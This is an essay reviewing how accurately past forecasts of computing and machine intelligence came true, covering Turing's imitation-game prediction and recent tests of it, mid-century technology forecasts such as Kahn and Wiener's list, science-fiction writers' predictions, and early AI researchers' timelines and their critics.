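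Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the earlier five-minute games with participants from Prolific, who were recruited the same way, the rates were 65% for LLaMa and 27% for ELIZA. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but not enough for them to reliably tell either language model from a person.

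In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had learned from much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own persona, which answers the complaint that results depend on the researchers' prompt. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small, but just large enough to make a rate of correct identification above 70% unlikely. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

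Software can find evidence that the interrogators in the five-minute experiments missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from those experiments. The interrogators had judged 55% of the pairs correctly, while the detection program GPTZero judged 89% correctly and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly. The imitation was therefore far from perfect, but average interrogators, the subject of Turing's forecast, could not see the difference.

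Wellyanto and colleagues have since tried a harder game, in which a model imitates a particular person and the judges are that person's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not enough to rule out guessing.

### Late programs or too little memory?

OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 810 gigabytes, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Turing's 10^9 bits would hold about 62 million parameters at 16 bits each, or 250 million at four bits each. No published experiment has shown a system that small playing the imitation game as well as people do, though ELIZA's near miss suggests that a small program could reach the lower threshold of 30%.

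On one reading of this record, Turing's memory estimate was right and the programs came 25 years late. He had always thought programming was the main problem, and in 2000 few leading researchers were working on it. The size of LLaMa does not refute his estimate, because the model holds far more than the game requires. It can write computer code and answer questions in several languages, and to pass as an introverted young person, its output must leave out most of its knowledge. A program that could only play that character might be much smaller.

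The other reading is that 10^9 bits was never enough. Turing started with estimates of the brain's storage capacity that spanned a factor of 100,000, chose the low end, and assumed that conversation needed only a fraction of that. LLaMa's 6.5 × 10^12 bits is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Turing may have badly underestimated how much ordinary knowledge a five-minute chat can draw on.

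The date does not show whether the program came late or Turing underestimated the memory it needed, because either can produce the same delay. If his estimate was 6,500 times too low, memory needed almost 13 more doublings, which take 25 years at one doubling every two years. Counting from 2000, that leads to 2025, the year Jones and Bergen released their results. The match is partly luck, since ordinary computers in 2025 did not have 810 gigabytes of working memory and the models ran in data centres.

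A lack of memory may not have held programmers back in either case. ASCI White, a supercomputer that IBM built for the US government in 2000, had about 6 terabytes of memory, enough to hold seven copies of LLaMa. But Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model, and ASCI White would have needed nearly 100,000 years to do that many at its top speed. On this evidence, Turing's most serious mistake was about speed, because he did not foresee how much computing it would take to teach a machine. He was right that teaching a machine would be quicker than writing out its knowledge by hand, since sixty programmers working at his rate would take about 300,000 years to write as many digits as LLaMa contains.

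Researchers could test Turing's memory estimate by limiting each of the best small models to 125 megabytes in total, with no internet access, and entering them in five-minute games against people. If interrogators made the right identification no more than 70% of the time, the estimate was high enough. A failure would not show that it was too low, so researchers would need to repeat the test every year with models of many sizes. If the smallest model that passes keeps shrinking towards 125 megabytes, that favours the explanation that the memory was sufficient but the programs came late. If its size levels off far above that, Turing's estimate was too low. ELIZA would have to play too, since a small model that barely beats it may owe its score to careless interrogators.

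## General technology forecasts for 2000, made from 1949 to 1967

Unlike Turing, most people who wrote about the year 2000 over the next two decades did not work with computers every day. They gave computers at most a line or two in long lists of forecasts about housework, medicine and space travel. Researchers have since scored several of these lists, so we can compare the accuracy of forecasts about computing with that of the rest and, to some extent, do the same for forecasts about thinking machines.

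### Two popular forecasts of 1950

In February 1950, eight months before Turing's paper appeared, *Popular Mechanics* printed *Miracles You'll See In The Next Fifty Years* (Kaempffert, 1950), an account of ordinary life in 2000 that followed an imaginary suburban family called the Dobsons. Kaempffert was the science editor of the *New York Times*. To stay close to reality, he made it a rule to describe only processes and inventions that laboratories were already working on.

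The rule worked well for him in communications and cooking. The Dobsons' neighbours send five-page letters by facsimile in a minute, businessmen hold meetings by television, and Jane Dobson thaws a frozen steak in an electronic stove. Rich people cross the Atlantic in three hours by supersonic plane. Fax machines, video conferences, microwave ovens and Concorde all existed by 2000. But Jane also cleans her living room with a hose, the family keeps a helicopter on the roof, and chemical factories turn old rayon underwear into candy. He was too cautious about space. He thought nobody would have flown around the moon by 2000, but three astronauts did in 1968.

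Computers appear twice in Kaempffert's forecast. In a helicopter factory, holes in a roll of paper control every machine, and the few people in sight are there to respond when a vacuum tube burns out. Kaempffert thought this equipment would seem to have "something like intelligence", although the machines he described only followed a fixed list of steps. Factories later used computer-controlled tools, but with far more workers than he expected. Vacuum tubes had been replaced long before 2000. Bell Labs had announced the transistor in 1948, so his own rule should have led him to include it.

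The other computer predicts the weather, more accurately than anyone could before 1980, by solving thousands of equations a minute. This hardly extrapolated computer speed, since the US Army's ENIAC could already do 5,000 additions a second. Far faster machines turned out not to be enough. University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future* recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to forecast by computer about ten years later and realised that he could never measure the starting weather precisely enough, because tiny errors grow into large ones. Forecasts have still improved as hardware has, but far more slowly, gaining roughly one day of useful range per decade while computers became many times faster each decade.

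Thirteen Associated Press reporters, specialists in subjects from foreign affairs to movies, wrote a joint forecast that December. Gizmodo's *How Experts Think We'll Live in 2000 A.D. (1950)* collects the highlights. The reporters expected every pedestrian to carry a telephone and platforms in space to watch the whole globe. They thought American farms and factories could support 300 million people, which was close to the actual population of 281 million. They also expected a third world war, the end of radio broadcasting, and women more than six feet tall. They predicted that living standards would be eight times as high, but the actual increase was roughly threefold.

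None of the highlights mentions a computer. The reporters thought that a whisper into an intercom would be enough to close a window or start the coffee, but apparently didn't consider what kind of machine could recognise the words. Others did wonder how much machines would take over. In January 1950 *Redbook* magazine asked four experts, including the novelist Aldous Huxley, whether the machine would replace man, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Aldous Huxley's Predictions for 2000 A.D.*

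Well-informed writers seem to have been able to overlook computers only until about 1950. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho studied opinions published from the mid-1940s to 1964 about the future of computers. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* reprints their conclusion that experts failed to foresee the importance of computers only before 1950. In the 1950s expectations became wildly optimistic, and they would have been wrong if sales had not grown just as wildly. From about 1958 expectations were more realistic.

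### Expert panels in the 1960s

Much of the work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, depended on guesses about the next fifty years, and almost nobody had tested a way of making them. Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried asking experts systematically in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

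The experts on each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. They never debated face to face, because Gordon and Helmer didn't want persuasive talkers or majority opinion to sway them. Between rounds, the researchers told everyone how the answers had varied and asked people with unusual views to give their reasons. RAND called this the Delphi technique.

The researchers asked each expert how likely an event was to happen in each of several periods. From the answers they calculated the year by which that expert gave the event an even chance, then took the median across the panel. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and half of the experts' dates fell between 1972 and 1988.

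Some dates changed a lot between rounds. The median for drugs that control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 after Gordon and Helmer sharpened the wording and the panel's membership changed somewhat, and they could not tell what had caused the shift. If a change of wording can move a date by fifty years, the date is weak evidence of when the event will happen. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they warned that their method could not predict breakthroughs, only narrow down the dates of developments that people could extrapolate from the present.

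Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, looked back at the 1964 study for RAND. She counted automatic translators, grammar checkers and robots that eliminated some jobs among the hits. The misses included weapons that control gravity and a world population of 8 billion in 2100, as the population was already 7.8 billion when she wrote. But she checked only whether the things existed by 2020, not whether they arrived by the dates the panels gave. Muehlhauser found the study's phrase for machine intelligence in 2000, "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", almost impossible to score.

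Two years later, Time's *The Futurists* (1966) surveyed such forecasts. It explained the choice of 2000 by calling it "a rounded and romantic date" that was nearer than most people realised. According to Time, machines would produce so much by 2000 that every American would in effect be independently wealthy. By one estimate, even families in which nobody worked would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year, or about $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars. The median American household income in 2000 was about $42,000.

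One forecaster in the essay, John Fisher, expected that by 1984 people would spend only a third of their lives working, because there wouldn't be enough work for everyone. Instead, the share of Americans with jobs rose from 40% in 1966 to almost half in 2000. Forecasts like this about incomes and working hours were also forecasts about machine intelligence, because they could come true only if machines could do most of what workers did. After 34 years of growth in computing, machines still could not do that.

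### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most famous list of the decade appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It contains a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the table with the help of eight experts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. Each expert independently marked every forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for a prediction that was simply wrong, and 5 for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower,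 which is demanding because seven 2s and one 3 would fail. About 45% of the hundred forecasts passed.

The four highest-rated forecasts were for cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many applications of lasers. The four lowest-rated were for human hibernation lasting hours or days, hibernation lasting months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

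Albright then divided the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields. An earlier abstract of the study, also called *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists the other fields as transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

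These percentages depend heavily on who judges the forecasts. Rantanen (2007), who was compiling a similar list for the years up to 2040, counted only about 20 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations as having happened by 2000, less than half of Albright's figure for the same list and deadline.

#### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single forecast, but they came closer than most. They wrote that for each innovation one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two interpretations. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true, or they may have thought that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood", which could mean anything from about 65% to 90%.

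He prefers the first because of the next table in the book. It lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 25 were less likely than anything in the main table, every forecast in the main table must have had a probability above 83%.

Either way, the forecasters were too confident. Someone who gave every forecast a 92.5% chance and saw 45% come true would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Even at 65% confidence, the score would be 0.29. For computers and communication alone, 92.5% confidence and a hit rate of 80% give 0.18, so their confidence did little harm to their score in that field.

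Kahn and Wiener's table lists "very likely" innovations, which are hard to read as anything but predictions. They did say that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and they subtitled it a framework for speculation. Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to apply to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, and the table supports his reading.

#### Computers and thinking machines in the list

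The 80% score is only weak evidence about forecasts of machine intelligence, because the table contains very few of them. Most of its entries on computing are about equipment and who would use it. Besides business computers, Kahn and Wiener expected home computers that would help run the household and communicate with the outside world, shared computers that homes and firms would pay for by use, and personal pagers or even pocket telephones. Most of this was familiar by 2000, though people generally bought their own computers instead of renting time on shared ones.

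One entry goes further and predicts widespread use of computers for professional help, with a long list of examples, including calculation, design, literature searches, translation, teaching and medical diagnosis. The last example, the computer as a general intellectual collaborator, has a question mark. In 2000 engineers designed on screens and researchers searched the literature by computer. Free translation programs on the web gave the gist of a page but mangled its sentences. Few doctors let a program diagnose a patient, and nobody had a computer as a general collaborator. A judge could fairly mark the whole entry as right, but mainly because of the tasks that needed storage and arithmetic.

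Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence in the other table, with the less likely possibilities, which by their stated odds meant a chance of between one in six and five in six by 2000. It did not arrive, so their Brier score was between 0.03, which is reasonable, and 0.69, which is bad. They were rightly less sure about thinking machines than about business computers. AI researchers made much bolder forecasts about their own field in the same decade.

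### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright attributes the 80% to trends that anyone could see in 1967. The parts used in computers and communication had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and this continued for the rest of the century. He adds that cheap parts make it cheap to experiment, so more people try new uses, and what they learn helps keep the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similarly sustained trends.

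This is plausible, and it fits what Farmer and Lafond found about hardware costs. But Albright looked for an explanation after seeing the scores, and other explanations fit them equally well. The computing forecasts may have been easier. In 1967 large firms already used computers and satellites already relayed television across the Atlantic, so Kahn and Wiener needed only to predict more of both, whereas nobody had yet put a human being into hibernation. Or any optimist might have done well, because wild optimism about computing happened to be correct. A better test of Albright's explanation would be to score forecasts about other technologies whose costs were falling steadily at the time, and compare them with equally bold forecasts about technologies whose costs were not.

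Seeing the trends didn't help every forecaster. In 1968, forecasters at RCA, an electronics company that made computers, expected Americans to have at most 220,000 computers in 2000, and they considered this figure optimistic. By 1989 Americans already had about 45 million, two hundred times as many. Computers in 1968 were large and expensive and needed skilled operators, and RCA's estimate makes sense only if computers were going to stay that way.

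In the same year, Boehm (1968) at RAND predicted the opposite. *Third-Generation Computer Trends* forecast that computers would be 200 times faster, 1,000 times smaller and 500 times cheaper by 1975, mainly because of integrated circuits. Costs would have to halve about every nine months to fall that far in seven years. At the rate Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, they would fall about thirtyfold in that time. Boehm was therefore probably much too optimistic about price, but even a thirtyfold fall would have made RCA's figure badly wrong.

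Boehm also noticed that engineers at one company kept using old designs because they had programs to analyse those but not the new ones. Better machines did not help them until somebody wrote software to analyse the new designs, a limit that no hardware trend would have revealed.

Unlike RCA's forecasters, who gave a number, Kahn and Wiener mostly used adjectives. Their forecast of "pervasive" business use of computers would have been correct whether the country had one million computers or a hundred million. A list of innovations in such general terms mostly tests whether forecasters predicted the direction of computing, which steady trends made easy in the 1960s.

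### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kahn and Wiener were professional forecasters with one famous list. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research company Arb to study how more casual forecasters did. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had told him that nobody can foresee such things. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He excluded their fiction from the study.

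Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how the researchers collected 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They searched these texts with software and by hand for anything that looked like a prediction, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. Contractors helped score the rest. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's results cover only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, many of which had target dates well after 2000.

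Each prediction got 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The researchers also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from 1 to 5. A 1 was general knowledge, a 2 was expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but in line with existing trends, a 4 went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and a 5 had no trend behind it. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases and counts 4s and 5s as difficult.

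| Predictions judged correct | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Only about what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also thought that cars would travel a foot or two off the ground. Clarke was right about as often, but many of his correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Karnofsky rounds Heinlein's rate to about 35% and calls his record bad, since several of his successes were predictions like "no time travel". Heinlein did correctly expect that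 scientists in 2000 would know a great deal about the brain without having solved the mystery of consciousness.

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy and culture. Asimov was right about those effects 32% of the time, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 19%. Wise found the same pattern in American forecasts from 1890 to 1940.

#### Problems with the grades

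The raw data that Arb published includes the graders' notes, and some grades are hard to defend. Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 predicted that robots would work as crime fighters. This was graded correct on the evidence of a machine that Dallas police used to kill a suspect in 2016, but officers steered that machine by remote control. Another prediction graded correct was that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, although a grader wrote that it was almost too vague to mean anything. In 1960 Clarke imagined machines that would assemble solid objects "from the atoms upwards". This was graded as a correct forecast of 3D printing, although 3D printers do not assemble objects from individual atoms.

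Other grades were too harsh. The graders marked large-scale fish farming as wrong for 2019, even though farms supplied about half of the fish that people ate that year. They also changed some grades after readers complained. For example, they moved Heinlein's 1949 prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent from correct to ambiguous.

Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, repeated part of the exercise with language models, using a newspaper article by Asimov. A model extracted ten predictions that matched the original study's and gave seven of them the same score. Its other scores were generally harsher. Ten predictions are too few to correct the published rates, but they suggest that a second judge would disagree with a fair number of the grades.

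The treatment of ambiguous cases matters even more. Clarke's 47% success rate leaves out 48 predictions that were ambiguous or near misses. Counting them as wrong lowers his rate to 40%, and counting them as right raises it to 54%.

Hindsight may have biased the difficulty ratings. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones, yet Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions and 45% of the others, and Asimov was also slightly better on the difficult ones. The numbers are small, so this could be chance. But the raters were working in 2022 and knew how things had turned out. They may have been more likely to rate a precise prediction as difficult if it had come true, because a failed one can look merely silly in hindsight. If so, the "difficult" rows in the table make Asimov and Clarke look better than they were.

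The study contains only a few intelligence forecasts. In the 1986 book, Clarke expected that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". A grader gave this 1 point, as "not right but not totally wrong". The grader gave 2 points to the prediction that doctors would use computers for a second opinion, and 0 to the prediction that computers would program computers and thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Products that write code from English descriptions appeared a few years after 2019. Three predictions are too few to give a meaningful hit rate, but the most ambitious of them came true later than forecast, as Turing's did.

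#### Is a record like this good enough?

Karnofsky concluded that the three records together were mediocre but far from hopeless. Writers guessing off the cuff were right nearly half the time about events thirty or more years away, and many of their predictions were not obvious. Kahn and Wiener had a similar success rate of 45%, and Karnofsky thought that people who make interesting predictions often get 40 to 50% of them right. He thought the old forecasters' main mistake was sounding too certain. He expects careful modern forecasts about AI to do better because the forecasters state probabilities and weigh counterarguments.

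The point about confidence is a good one, and Kahn and Wiener illustrate it clearly. But nobody asked other people in 1964 or 1967 how likely they thought the same predictions were, so there is no baseline, and Karnofsky admits that he had to judge informally whether the records were good. A hit rate near one half may also have little to do with foresight, because writers rarely print predictions that every reader already expects or that they themselves think impossible. The mixture of predictions that remains would tend to have a middling hit rate anyway.

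His choice of authors may not have removed all the luck either, because a writer whose picture of the future looked ridiculous within twenty years would have found it harder to remain one of the "big three". Hardly any of the predictions resemble a forecast that machines will match people at most mental tasks, so getting telephone screens right is weak evidence about whether such a forecast would be accurate.

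### Comparing the hit rates

Karnofsky mentions two more studies that scored forecasts, with overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. He had read only their abstracts, and says the figures are difficult to interpret without a feel for how hard the predictions were. A forecaster with worse judgement can score higher by choosing safer subjects or shorter time spans.

Differences in scoring could also account for much of a gap that size. Albright's and Rantanen's scores for the same list differ by 25 points, and Clarke's rate changes by 14 points depending on how ambiguous cases are counted. Missing evidence is another problem. In the follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents and considered 761 fit to check, but validated only 435. If forecasts that came true leave more evidence than those that failed, such a study will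 overstate forecasters' accuracy.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Forecasts about hardware and its direct uses did better in these comparisons. Albright's judges marked 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as right, and about half or fewer in every other field. No study of these lists compares forecasts of what computers would be with forecasts of what they would be able to think about, although that comparison matters most for machine intelligence. The general forecasters of 1949 to 1967 made too few forecasts about what computers would be able to think about to allow it.

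## AI researchers' forecasts from 1957 to 1973

AI researchers were much more willing than general forecasters to say when machines would think. Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of their forecasts in the original texts for a separate study and concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The best-known forecasts from those years failed, some by decades. But most were not based on hardware forecasts, so their failure is only weak evidence against predicting machine intelligence from hardware.

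### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The two had recently worked with the programmer Cliff Shaw on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a book on logic. Simon claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He added that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

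Simon gave no date for that, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs or statements about them. According to a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, the two men based these predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". They were extrapolating from about two years of research, not from any trend in computer memory or speed.

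None of the four had clearly come true by November 1967. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. The music prediction is hard to score because it depends on which critics count. An audience in Oregon in 1997 mistook a program's imitation of Bach for Bach's own work, but Simon and Newell had specified critics. Psychologists adopted ideas from computing, but never for most of their theories.

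The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the speech in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). He advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. This is shrewd advice for avoiding embarrassment, because a single invention can refute a prediction that something will never happen, while a forecaster who said it would happen soon can always claim to have been early.

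### When did a machine prove an important theorem?

The answer depends on how important the theorem has to be and how much help the machine is allowed. There are at least four candidates.

| Result | Year | The machine's part | Reason not to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lemma in lattice theory | about 1966 | Helped to prove an open conjecture | Minor result, and people guided the program |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Checked nearly 2,000 cases | People devised the proof |
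| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | Found the whole proof | Mattered mainly to specialists |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Found much of the proof | A mathematician guided the approach |

The lattice theory result is the only one that met Simon and Newell's deadline, and hardly anyone would call it important. The Robbins conjecture is a stronger candidate. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians tried and failed to settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough. Moravec later said the work took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer.

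The fastest computer in 1967, the CDC 6600, ran at about 3 MIPS and would have needed more than a year and a half for the same search. It also had only about one megabyte of memory, while EQP used about thirty. At one doubling every two years, memory would have reached thirty megabytes in about ten years. By this rough comparison, hardware seems to explain about a third of the 29-year delay, and better methods, or more interest in the problem, seem to explain the rest.

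*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

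Simon and Newell's prediction therefore came true 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture is important enough, and at most 59 if it isn't. A strict judge could still say it hasn't come true, because they predicted that a machine would "discover and prove" a theorem, and people had stated both conjectures long before a machine proved them.

### Forecasts of machines as capable as people

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this forecast, his boldest, to 1965 because he reprinted it in a book that year. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving people face to face.

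But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging, and machines are scarce, total output is higher when machines keep the books and people dig, although the machines are better at both. Simon could therefore expect machines to be able to do every job and people to keep many of those jobs. On that reading he did forecast human-level AI, at least for paid work, and he was wrong, since in 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room or take dictation from a stranger.

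#### Good's estimates of size and cost

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave more attention to the machine's cost. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once a machine costing perhaps $100 million was good enough to design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

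In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Good said in 1962 that the main problem was to build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is limited by its small brain. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10^8.7 dollars, give or take a factor of ten, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

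In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years, which was about fifteen years later than his 1959 estimate. Nobody had built one by 2000 or by 2004, the end of his 1970 range.

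Good attributes the difference between a lizard and Newton mainly to hardware, an early version of the claim that a certain amount of hardware is enough for a certain ability. He gives a cost but no date. To give a date, he would also have needed to know when someone could program the lizard, and he had no trend to show that.

#### Minsky in 1961, 1967 and 1970

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was then 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing this happen, though "may" made the forecast cautious. By 1967 he was bolder, convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and that people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this was due between 1992 and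 1997. His evidence was a list of programs that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with some ordinary language. Like Simon and Newell, he extrapolated from what programs could already do.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, who quoted him as expecting a machine with ordinary human intelligence between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot that Darrach had come to see, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get along a straight corridor.

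The article contains so many errors that its quotation should not count against Minsky. His own later account is also doubtful. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and it is hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote in 1967.

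### McCarthy on speed and ideas

McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to Moravec. By the 1970s he thought nobody could know how long it would take, because the field still lacked some basic ideas. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years.

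McCarthy thought that machine intelligence needed new ideas more than faster computers. He later wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Moravec, a former student in McCarthy's laboratory, argued the opposite. As with Turing's memory estimate, an intelligent program running on an old computer would prove McCarthy right. McCarthy's range of dates is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it follows from his view, because someone could find a missing idea at any time.

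A few others had been as cautious from the beginning. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime. The group's estimate left about fifteen years for this, but Licklider added that it might be ten years or 500.

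### Critics of the forecasts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimism in a 1965 paper for RAND and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that researchers kept mistaking early success on simple problems for the first step towards a general solution. A program might search thousands of possibilities one at a time, whereas a person notices what matters without listing the alternatives, and uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence. Dreyfus thought no set of explicit rules would capture these skills, in which case running the rules on a faster computer would not help.

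Muehlhauser considers this the most substantive criticism of the period and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. Dreyfus was right that the programs of the 1960s would not grow into general intelligence within a couple of decades, but he was less accurate about what computers could ever do. Later programs learned from examples to handle ambiguous language well, without anyone writing rules for it.

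#### Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, had no background in AI when Britain's Science Research Council asked him to review the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then wrote a critical survey in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists.

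Lighthill thought the field's disappointments had one general cause. The number of ways to combine facts or steps grows explosively as a problem gets larger, and researchers had failed to appreciate what this meant. In theorem proving, he reported, this growth quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

Suppose, for example, that a program tries every possible proof and has ten choices at each step. There are 10^*n* sequences of *n* steps, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. If speed doubles every two years, computers become ten times as fast in 6.6 years and about 16,000 times as fast between 1972 and 2000, which lets the program search just over four steps further. Hardware could therefore improve exactly as forecast while the program improved very slowly. This is a serious objection to the claim that ability rises at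 the same rate as hardware power, at least for programs that rely on blind search.

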